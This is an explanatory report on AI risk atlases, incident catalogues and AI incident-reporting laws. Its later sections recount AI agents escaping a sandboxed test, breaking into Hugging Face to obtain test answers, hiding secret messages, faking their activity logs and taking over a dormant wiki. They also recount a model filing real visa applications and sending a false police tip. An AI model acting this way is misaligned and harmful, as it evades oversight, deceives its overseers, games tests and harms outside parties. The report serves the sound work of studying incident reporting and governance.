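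3. A language model works out which risks in the atlas the answers point to, and rates the severity of each as high, medium or low.
4. The tool compares the available AI models by their scores on relevant tests and recommends one.
5. The team gets a report that explains each risk, gives the model's test scores and suggests safeguards. For toxic output, the scores cover social bias and safety. The team can then use the report to explain the risks to colleagues without a technical background.

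In *Risk Atlas Nexus*, Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues (2026) put the same chatbot through a newer, open-source tool that lets users choose between several risk lists. With NIST's list, the results include data privacy and confabulation. Confabulation seems more important for this chatbot, since an invented diagnosis could harm a patient much more than a rude reply.

Some of the suggested safeguards are programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs, such as IBM's Granite Guardian. The AI Alliance, an industry and research group involved in the project, also mentions work done by people, such as collecting more documentation and checking in with those affected. IBM's commercial governance software makes the atlas and a risk questionnaire available when a proposed use is reviewed for approval, and staff can add risks by hand. Recording why a risk does not apply is also useful, because the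 organisation can later show that it considered the risk.

The weak point is the language model's assessments. In one example from Daly and colleagues, the training data contained personal information and the average risk score was 52%. The model's output rated the risk as medium but also stated that the kind of personal information was unknown. For a hospital, that detail could change the rating. A person should catch such errors, but Piorkowski and colleagues point out that users may not know much about the risks they are reviewing. Vejsbjerg and colleagues report more than 5,700 visits to their online demonstration and positive informal feedback, which suggest interest in the tool but don't show that its shortlists are accurate.

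### From a shortlist to a test result

Once a risk is on the shortlist, someone has to decide how to test for it and what would count as a bad result. Eticas gives a full example for leaks of personal information. The test uses published results for an early version of GPT-4 from March 2023, so the numbers are of little use for judging current models, but the method still applies.

The testers put email addresses into the model's context (the text it is working from) and checked whether it would reveal them. With no encouragement, it revealed none. When the testers included one example of a model giving away such information, the tested model revealed addresses 51% of the time, and with three examples it did so 84% of the time. Eticas converts these rates to severity scores of 1, 4 and 5 out of 5 and bases the grade on the worst, so the model gets an E, the lowest grade.

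The most useful finding is that the model's protection held until someone made a slight effort to get around it. A company deciding whether to let the public use the model would want to know this, and the average leak rate across the three tests, 45%, doesn't show it.

Eticas uses a stricter severity scale when a model leaks personal information that it memorised in training. The top score starts at a leak rate of 30% instead of 60%, because the person concerned may not know that the model has the information. This is reasonable, though Eticas calls the thresholds a first attempt. The score mostly measures how often the model fails a test and takes little account of how much damage a leak does, which depends on whether it exposes an email address or a psychiatric record. Eticas partly allows for this by saying that a single leak may justify a higher score in regulated settings.

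### How likely and how bad

Counting entries in an atlas does not show which risks are likely. In the MIT repository, AI welfare appears in 3% of the frameworks and risks from interactions between multiple AI systems in 7%, but these figures measure how much attention the topics had received when the frameworks were written. Some ideas also count more than once because frameworks borrow from one another. For example, the repository includes several closely related taxonomies of language model risks.

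The MIT team acknowledges that the repository does not record how likely or severe each risk is. It nevertheless suggests that regulators could address human-caused risks through training requirements and AI-caused risks through technical standards. Each category's share of the entries is a poor guide to how much effort it deserves, because an entry describing a nuisance would count as much as one describing a pandemic.

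Several members of the same team tried to fill the gap by asking experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 people from 37 countries about the repository's 24 subdomains. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

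For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to something like democracy or privacy on the scale of a whole civilisation. The experts did this once on the assumption that nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective ones. These five risks had the highest average severity without new safeguards:

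| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if no new safeguards are added. Assuming new safeguards, they still put five risks above 10% and all 24 at 5% or more. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable, and governments and developers of general-purpose AI the most responsible for acting.

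These numbers are alarming but easy to misread. A loss of $100 billion, about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, is enough to count as a catastrophe, so a 10% chance of catastrophe is not a 10% chance of a million deaths. The team first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after finding that some risks already cause more damage than that each year. Two experts could give the same percentage while one is thinking about unemployment and the other about bioweapons.

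The percentages cannot be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe, because the risks are not independent. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon would count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%, but Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results this way. The order of the top five risks means little, since their average severities are almost identical.

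The estimates may also be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and each rated only the risks they knew about, which may be the ones that worry them most. In earlier research, such specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme events than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. But specialists may know about dangers that a good general forecaster has never considered, and there are few past AI catastrophes to check either group's estimates against. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, and 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America.

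Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's public summary of the project, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is less careful in one headline, which states as fact that 18 of the risks "carry" a probability of at least 10%.

The atlas's categories affect the answers too. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a government's autonomous weapons programme and one person misusing a chatbot, and splitting it would probably have produced two lower numbers. The team left AI welfare out of its main charts because none of the types of harm on the scale could happen to an AI system.

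The study is more useful to a government deciding where to spend money than to the team with the medical chatbot. The experts judged false information worldwide, so their 12.8% is almost no help in estimating how often one hospital's chatbot will invent a diagnosis. The team would have to test the chatbot on the kinds of symptoms the hospital's patients describe and find out whether a nurse checks the advice before anyone acts on it.

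## How an incident catalogue turns reports into records of harm

A clinic can learn from a risk atlas that AI software sometimes invents facts. An incident catalogue records cases in which this reportedly happened to someone. In August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC published a story about a patient who had agreed to let an AI system transcribe an appointment with a urologist. The system falsely added that the patient used psychedelic mushrooms. By mid-September, the AI Incident Database had listed the case as Incident 1695.

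### From a news story to an incident

Anyone can send the database a story, and its staff also look for stories themselves. The submission form asks for the web address, title, author, publication date and full text. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give the editors five questions to ask about it:

1. Is there a specific event? A general trend is not enough, but one appointment with one doctor is.
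2. Is there an identifiable AI system? The editor need not know which product it was, but a source must show that AI played a part.
3. Did the AI help to cause the harm? The editor asks whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.
4. Was there harm or near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience? A false drug history in a medical record seems to qualify.
5. Is the evidence adequate? At least one source has to support the main facts.

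The question about cause rules out some stories that mention AI prominently. If a company gathers employees' data for an AI project and leaks it through misconfigured access controls, no AI helped cause the leak. The threshold for harm rules out most outages, even when thousands of users complain that a chatbot is down. An invented legal citation counts once a lawyer files it in court, but normally doesn't if someone catches it in a private draft.

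These rules have grown case by case because, according to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*, experts have never agreed on what counts as AI. Some older entries may therefore not meet the current rules.

Before creating an incident, the editor searches for an existing one about the same event. The database stores the news story as a *report*, a piece of evidence, while the *incident* is the editors' short account of what happened. If the urologist's patient sued, news of the lawsuit would become another report under Incident 1695. Similarly, if a regulator investigates a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance, the regulator's notice belongs with the original incident. In the March 2026 figures, incidents averaged about four reports each.

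The editor then fills in the core fields. One of Atherton and McGregor's examples is a bankruptcy motion by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained AI-generated errors. Under their rules, the record would look roughly like this:

| Field | What the editor enters | For the bankruptcy motion |
|---|---|---|
| Title | A short, cautious statement of the event | The firm, the case and the AI-generated errors |
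| Date | When the event happened, if known | The day the firm filed the motion |
| Description | About 500 characters on the event, the AI's role and the harm | One neutral paragraph |
| Alleged developer | Whoever built the AI system | Blank, unless a source identifies the developer |
| Alleged deployer | Whoever used it | Sullivan & Cromwell; law firms |
| Alleged harmed or nearly harmed parties | People, institutions or interests | The court; the parties to the case |
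| Implicated systems | The product and its general type | AI-assisted legal drafting systems |

When they can, editors enter both a specific name and a general class, so a researcher can look up one firm or every case involving a law firm. Krawczyk and colleagues found that nearly all records had these core fields completed.

Stories can reach the database years late. In September 2026, its front page showed a newly added report about a police lieutenant in Kansas who had used licence-plate readers to monitor an estranged wife. The local news story about the arrest was from October 2022. Because of such delays, a chart of incidents by date of entry partly reflects how many reports the editors added in each period. A chart by date of event avoids this problem, but its counts for the most recent years will rise as older stories are added.

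### What "allegedly" covers

The editors record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true, which is why many titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". If later evidence undermines the claim that AI was involved, they may reclassify or remove the incident.

Often the facts are fairly clear but the AI's contribution is not. Incident 1691 involves a man who reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack in Zürich in 2024, in which three five-year-old boys were seriously hurt. According to the Swiss news story attached to the record, the indictment describes detailed planning, including practising on raw beef. To judge cause, the editors ask whether the event would have gone differently without the AI, and in this case it is far from obvious that it would have.

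The case is still worth recording because people who work on chatbot safeguards will want to know about it. But the guide defines an "implicated" system as one that played an important role, which it explicitly distinguishes from being the only cause or being proven defective. Anyone who cites Incident 1691 as an attack that ChatGPT caused is overstating the database entry.

### Incidents, issues and variants

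The database at first accepted only incidents. By 2022, stories that did not qualify had built up in the review queue, such as the one about the altered street sign that nobody had exploited. McGregor and colleagues created a class for these stories called the *issue*, which they defined as an alleged harm "that has yet to occur or be detected".

McGregor and colleagues borrowed the idea of a category for unconfirmed cases from computer security, where the CVE register lists a weakness whether or not anyone has exploited it. They also drew on aviation, where US operators must report accidents but can choose whether to report less serious incidents unless an authority demands it. They thought the category would encourage companies to disclose a problem first and argue about its classification later, especially if a law waived penalties for disclosing it.

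The editors' hardest example is facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. The database had received at least nine reports about it, but none identified a Palestinian whom the system had mistaken for someone else. The editors could have treated the system's existence as a violation of privacy and of the right to be free from discrimination. But soldiers at the checkpoint might impose much the same harm without the system, in which case it wouldn't count as the cause. Classifying the reports as issues keeps them in the database while people argue about this. The compromise isn't neutral, though, because anyone who considers the surveillance itself a harm will object to a label for harms that have yet to occur.

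The guide also partly defines a near miss by requiring that something outside the system prevent the harm. If a robot starts moving dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, that is near harm and therefore an incident. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, the event usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. A voice-cloning scam counts as near harm if a bank employee stops the victim's transfer at the last moment.

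By the same logic, errors that a clerk catches while checking an AI system's decisions would probably not count. The guide's definition of an AI system can include human operators and workflows, so the clerk is arguably a built-in safeguard.

The third kind of record, the *variant*, is a separate event that involves the same AI system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. If the checkpoint system misidentified hundreds of people, writing up each case separately would overwhelm the editors. If the transcription system in Incident 1695 invented a drug habit for another patient, that case could become AIID:1695.1 under the numbering scheme that McGregor and colleagues proposed. They hoped that large sets of variants would also give developers examples of failures to test new systems against.

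Editors have some discretion to create a new incident instead of a variant if merging the cases would obscure different people, places or responses. Another September 2026 entry concerns a former police officer in California who used licence-plate readers to track a lover and the lover's other partners. The equipment came from Flock Safety, as it did in the Kansas case, and the harm was similar, but each case has its own incident number. This is reasonable, since the officers worked for different forces and faced separate prosecutions. A stricter editor could have made one a variant of the other, which would have reduced the database's incident total by one.

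### The optional labels and CSET's four conditions

The core fields identify who was harmed but not the type of harm. The database relies on outside researchers to classify the harm by applying taxonomies to its incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) argues that the usefulness of these labels limits how much a collection can help prevent repeat incidents.

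One of the main taxonomies comes from Georgetown's CSET. In the framework behind it, Hoffmann and Frase set four conditions for an AI harm:

- There is an entity, meaning a person, place or thing, that suffers the harm.
- The harm occurred, or there was a reasonable probability that it could have.
- The harm is directly linked to the AI's behaviour and would not have happened without it.
- The system involved is an AI system.

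In 2017, a driverless metro train in Delhi crashed into a wall. The train used AI, but the crash happened because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check, so it was not an AI harm. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's AI had trouble classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised this one too late, so that case meets all four conditions.

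The framework deliberately leaves the definition of AI to its users, so a researcher who counts simple rule-based software as AI will find more AI harms in the same database than one interested only in generative models.

Hoffmann and Frase also separate tangible harms, which an outsider can observe and verify, from intangible ones. The Dutch tax authority's fraud-detection system wrongly accused thousands of families of cheating on childcare benefits, which left many in debt, a tangible harm. It also treated a second nationality as a sign of risk, and this unequal treatment is an intangible harm. CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms, though some of these, such as discrimination, are among the harms policymakers care about most.

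According to the AI Incident Database, two CSET annotators classify each case independently, other people review the results, and a random selection gets a further check. This process is slow, and by September 2024 only 214 of the database's more than 750 incidents had CSET labels. Sidhu and colleagues report that none of the database's taxonomies covers every incident.

A researcher who filters by one of these labels will miss every relevant incident that nobody has classified. The labelled cases are also a poor sample of the whole database. Hoffmann acknowledges that CSET did not choose its original set at random, and for that reason later checked the six mechanisms of harm against 200 randomly selected incidents. If 30% of the original labelled cases involved discrimination, for example, the share in the whole database could differ.

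### AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor

AIAAIC also selects its cases by hand, but its repository is broader, covering "incidents and controversies" involving algorithms and automation as well as AI. A public row over facial recognition could therefore qualify even if there were no known case of misidentification. This breadth suits a reader who wants to know what the public objects to, but someone counting injuries would have to remove the controversies first.

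The OECD uses software to do most of what the AI Incident Database's editors do. OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is a public website that draws on news from around the world. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the process:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the groups that have an AI-related tag, about 1,000 a day.
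2. A small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated, based on a summary.
3. The models then label each article from its text. If they disagree with the group's label, the most common label among the articles wins.
4. A language model reads three articles from different outlets and writes the title, summary and details such as the country and type of harm.
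5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a language model decides whether any of them describes the same event. If none does, the monitor creates a new entry.

No human editor is involved in any of these steps, which gives the monitor a broad reach. Within two days in November 2026, it added events from Serbia, Turkey, Bulgaria, South Korea and India. By contrast, Hoffmann and Frase found in March 2023 that more than 99% of the AI Incident Database's reports were in English.

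The automation also produces some strange entries. On 10 November, the monitor listed Microsoft's lobbying against a proposed US ban on Chinese data-centre parts as a hazard, because someone might misuse the parts to steal data. A day earlier, it had given the same label to a warning about AI-assisted hacking from Hyderabad's police commissioner. The summary described significant fraud caused by such attacks, but the explanation for the label was that no harm had yet occurred. The monitor publishes these explanations, so readers can at least see the contradiction.

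Another weakness is that the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. One entry from 10 November reports that Australia will create an AI regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June. The monitor classed this entry as an incident and dated it to November. If the monitor already had an entry for the breach, it now counts the same breach twice. An editor at the AI Incident Database would have attached the news about the regulator to the original incident.

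The two catalogues also treat statistics differently. The OECD's monitor classed a survey as an incident because the survey found that 19.1% of US workers replaced by AI were later asked to come back. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a study that reports a pattern without identifying particular events counts as an issue rather than an incident.

### Why the totals don't add up

The most recent available figures look like this:

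| Catalogue | What it counts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harms and near harms, chosen by editors | 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports (March 2026) |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies, chosen by editors | More than 4,500 reports (2026) |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards, chosen by software | About 18,935 (November 2026) |

The AIAAIC figure comes from *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which used both hand-curated collections to build a larger dataset. By September, the AI Incident Database's numbering had reached Incident 1697 and report 7977. These are identifiers rather than totals, and the number of incidents may be lower because editors retire the numbers of duplicates.

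Adding the figures would mix reports with events and count many events more than once, since a widely reported deepfake scam could easily appear in all three catalogues. Comparing them is also misleading, because the OECD's total is almost fourteen times the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database but includes hazards, such as a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years.

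Combining the collections properly requires working out which reports describe the same event. For each report, Zhang and colleagues' software finds the 150 others closest in wording and the 150 closest in extracted facts, such as the people and AI systems involved. It then estimates whether the report describes the same event as each of these. Zhang and colleagues exclude general discussion of AI risks, because an article without a specific event gives the software too little to match.

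All three catalogues depend heavily on what becomes public. Hoffmann points out that journalists favour striking stories and subjects already under debate, so the AI Incident Database probably overrepresents deliberate misuse relative to the less striking harms of systems that work as intended. Atherton and McGregor add that wealthy countries and well-known companies are likely to be overrepresented. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sensibly treats the monitor's data as a record of media coverage. It sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks whether each theme's share of coverage is rising or falling.

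Public submissions fill some of the gaps, but they are voluntary. Turri and Dzombak (2022) suggested that an anonymous option might encourage more people to report incidents, as confidential reporting has in aviation. Some laws now require companies to report certain incidents to governments, but an AI system's mistake that a clinic quietly corrects will probably not appear in any of these catalogues.

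### Rating how bad an incident was

A wrongly blocked account and a fatal crash each count as one incident, so researchers at MIT have added severity ratings. Their AI Incident Tracker classifies the incidents in the AI Incident Database by the causes and domains used in MIT's risk repository. It also rates the harm. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* describes the scale, which has 13 types of harm, such as physical harm, property damage and financial loss, and five levels for each, from negligible to catastrophic. Ten types come from CSET's work, and MIT added psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and epistemic harm, which broadly means damage to people's ability to know what is true.

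A language model reads the reports and assigns the levels, using software that the company Arcola AI built and runs. Because an incident can cause several types of harm, it can count under several headings. For example, Incident 1695 might be rated "moderate" for psychological harm and "negligible" for property damage. The counts under all 13 headings therefore add up to far more than the number of incidents.

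"Negligible" is also ambiguous, because it covers both minor harm and incidents with no reported harm of that type. Suppose a false drug history led a doctor to withhold a painkiller, but the journalist never asked about the patient's treatment. The physical harm would probably be rated negligible, just as it would if the journalist had asked and found nothing wrong.

According to MIT, the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. This is encouraging, but its value depends on how well the experts agree. If they often differ over intangible harms, as CSET's annotators did, a model that matches them will be unreliable for those harms too. MIT uses spot checks to improve the model and advises people to treat the trends as indicative and check them with further analysis.

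The scale also leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. In November 2026, the OECD's monitor recorded that the airline Qantas would cut 850 jobs as it outsourced work and adopted more AI, which is a specific event that a catalogue can list. If 1,000 small firms each cut ten jobs because of AI, 10,000 people would be out of work, nearly twelve times as many. But hardly any of those cuts would make the news, and a model that rated them one at a time would rate each as a small loss.

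For the same reason, the tracker's levels are not interchangeable with those in Saeri and colleagues' survey of experts. The survey's levels cover the total harm from a type of risk over five years, while the tracker's cover a single event. A risk could be catastrophic by the survey's measure without producing any single incident with that rating in the tracker.

### A common form for reports

Many of these problems start with the information a catalogue receives. A news story may not name the product and rarely explains how the developer trained it. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a standard form that governments and other organisations could use for voluntary and compulsory reports.

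They began with 88 possible questions from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and an OECD website on product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that covered important gaps. The resulting 29 criteria fall into eight groups, with the seven compulsory ones in italics here:

| Group | Number | What the form asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 9 | *Title*; *description*; *how the AI is related to the incident*; *who is submitting the report*; *supporting material*; date; country; product and version; developer or deployer |
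| Harm details | 4 | *Severity*; *type of harm*; amount of harm; any unintended or wrongful use |
| People and planet | 3 | Who was affected; effects on human rights; relevant AI principles |
| Economic context | 4 | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; how widely the system was in use |
| Data and input | 1 | Any link to the training data |
| AI model | 3 | Any link to the model itself; usage rights; interaction between several AI systems |
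| Task and output | 2 | What the system does; how much it can do without a person |
| Other information | 3 | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; anything else |

The form could collect details that journalists seldom find out. Someone at the company that made the transcription system could report which version produced the false mention of drug use, how to reproduce the error and what the company had done about it. The technical questions are optional, so people outside the company could still report the case, but those fields may stay as empty as the optional labels in the AI Incident Database.

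Some of the answer options are awkward. The severity scale runs from "hazard" and "serious hazard" through "incident" and "serious incident" to "disaster", so it combines how bad something was with whether it happened. A near miss that could have killed hundreds of people would presumably be a "serious hazard", a step below an incident that did minor damage. The question about the AI's role offers "overreliance and intentional misuse" as a single option, so the same answer covers a patient who trusted a chatbot too much and a fraudster. The optional question about wrongful use can separate them if the person filling in the form answers it.

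It is also surprising that a report can be complete without a date, a country or the name of the product. This makes it easier for people who know little about the system to report a problem. But Perset and colleagues let organisations make more questions compulsory. The date and product would be good candidates, because without them it is hard to tell whether two reports describe the same event.

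## How reporting laws decide which harms count

The editors of an incident catalogue can accept a doubtful case and label it as doubtful. But a law that makes companies report incidents has to specify which events count, because a company must tell the authorities about those within a few days and can usually keep the others private.

### What companies have to report

The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, sets out the definition, which covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

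- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Each of these is damage that has already occurred, so a near miss does not count.

California's law, SB 53, requires developers of "frontier" models, broadly the most powerful ones, to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of them require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The other kind, which is closer to a hazard, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such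 behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, define "critical safety incident" the same way. The table compares the reporting duties in the EU, California and New York.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authority, or in some cases the EU's AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure |
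| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's provider | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
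| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | DIGIT, a new state agency | 72 hours |

The deadlines for high-risk systems come from the European Commission's *Article 73* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the deadlines for general-purpose models come from a voluntary code of practice. The 72-hour figure for New York comes from a secondary source, FoxxeLabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*, so a company should check it against the statute.

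The EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems does not apply yet. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules. The Latvian central bank also lists the Commission's reporting guidance as a draft. The duty for general-purpose models already applies, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the July amendments did not postpone it.

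The EU code calls for a much more detailed report than California does. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Under the EU code, a company also describes the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the available evidence and the root cause. It updates the report every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then files a final version within 60 days.

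The EU code's root-cause reports should also include related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses. But a company has to supply this information only when it has a serious incident to report, so near misses alone do not trigger a report.

The public sees little of what companies report. California's reporting rules, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, exempt the reports from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature an annual summary with the details anonymised and combined. Article 73 requires national authorities to pass reports on to the European Commission but does not require anyone to publish them. Public incident catalogues will therefore still depend mainly on journalists and on what companies choose to disclose.

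California lets members of the public file reports through the same confidential portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

### The Hugging Face breach

The OpenAI case of July 2026 is the best test of these thresholds so far. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The AI agents got online and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

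On 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told state lawmakers that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody was hurt, so the only part of the definition that could apply was the one about deception, and its conditions must all hold at once:

- **The model deceived its developer.** In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was unclear, because public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence is stronger now. Mission Local reports that the evaluation group METR later found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.
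- **The test was not designed to provoke the deception.** This arguably holds. OpenAI wanted to see hacking inside the test environment, not an attack on a real company.
- **The incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, since the breach did limited financial damage and is a long way from 50 deaths. Someone could reasonably reply that agents escaping a test and falsifying their logs are just the kind of warning sign the law should catch.

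The official's reading is therefore defensible, although it predates METR's findings. But a company has to decide whether its model was deceptive, and whether catastrophe has become more likely, before it knows whether it must report. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to help answer those questions.

SB 53 does not aim to cover all security problems at AI companies, as a spokesperson for the office told Mission Local, but a law could leave out ordinary data breaches and still cover attacks by a developer's own models. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that an earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, would have covered this attack, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity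 incidents* for Fortune.

A company can still face other legal action over an incident that falls below the reporting threshold. California's attorney general announced an investigation, and *California sues OpenAI over AI test safety after Hugging Face breach* (News Made Clear, 2026) reported in November that the state had sued, alleging inadequate safeguards and monitoring. News Made Clear is a minor outlet, so its report of the lawsuit needs confirmation.

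OpenAI did notify authorities in Europe of the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that it was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, but the Act's own list of outcomes does not mention cybersecurity. To be reportable, a breach presumably has to qualify as something on that list, such as serious harm to property, and a smaller breach might not.

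Another OpenAI case probably did not meet the EU's threshold for reporting. In May, according to Mission Local, the company's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI confirmed the episode in September after Reuters reported it. Of the four outcomes, Hennis finds only property damage arguable, since nobody was using the wiki.

The wiki did little damage, but it was evidence that OpenAI's agents were communicating in ways nobody had authorised, about two months before the Hugging Face breach became public. A law that covered near misses and control failures might have brought the wiki to a regulator's attention in time. No one can know whether the regulator would have understood its importance or acted on it. OpenAI said in September that the industry lacks a clear standard for reporting such behaviour and promised a framework.

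### The visa forms and the federal definition

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted a real US government form when it was supposed to fill in a practice copy. The practice copy had failed to load, and the model found the real form on a State Department website. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government.

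This incident probably would not count under SB 53, because nobody was injured and nothing in Hoefer's account suggests that the model was deceiving Anthropic. The 20 unusable forms are probably not serious harm under the EU's definition either. But the model went from a test into a live government process without anyone telling it to, which matters a lot to anyone deciding how much freedom to give such systems.

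US federal agencies have since adopted a definition that fits much better. Three things happened within about a week in October, according to Hoefer:

1. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, told developers to disclose any incident with their models at once and to repair the damage quickly.
2. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.
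3. The standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents.

The agencies' guidance uses the term "super intelligence control incident" for cases where an AI agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and so undermines its operator's controls. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance also defines a control near miss, which creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Companies can report both to the three agencies.

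The definition excludes cases caused mainly by an attacker's instructions. If a stranger's email tricks an AI office assistant into leaking files, that is a security problem but not a control incident. The agencies therefore don't have to decide whether an AI agent can be malicious, only whether somebody else was directing it.

The table compares how the reporting rules would apply to four cases. The answers are inferences from the definitions, except those for the Hugging Face breach under the EU and California rules and for the wiki under the EU rules.

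| Case | EU serious incident? | California critical safety incident? | Federal control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes, according to Herbosch | No, according to state officials | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents use a dormant wiki as a message board | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| Anthropic's model files visa applications | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
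| A hiring tool marks women down | Yes, if it breaches EU equality law; providers must report from December 2027 | No | No |

The federal definition covers the three cases involving agents, but reporting under it is voluntary. The task force said that companies "must" disclose incidents, but the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused. In early November, Hoefer said the government was still building the reporting system.

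The biased hiring tool in the last row may affect far more people than the visa forms did, but it is not a loss of control and need not involve a frontier model. Of these three definitions, only the EU's covers it, so a state could receive every report that SB 53 requires and learn nothing about discrimination.

### Deadlines that start with discovery

Anthropic also disclosed that a model under test had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company did not notice until late September, and it told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay.

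California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and the EU's starts when the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of it. So if the false tip had been reportable under either law, Anthropic might still have met the deadline. A short deadline makes a company report quickly once it knows about a problem, but doesn't make it look for problems. A company that monitors its models poorly will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report.

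*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, treats the discovery of incidents as a central weakness. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but the public learned of the recent cases from independent researchers, companies' voluntary disclosures, firms breached by AI agents, and government evaluators. GovAI wants rules on what data developers must preserve and more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions back to whoever was running it, which would have helped Hugging Face in July.

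### Should more events count?

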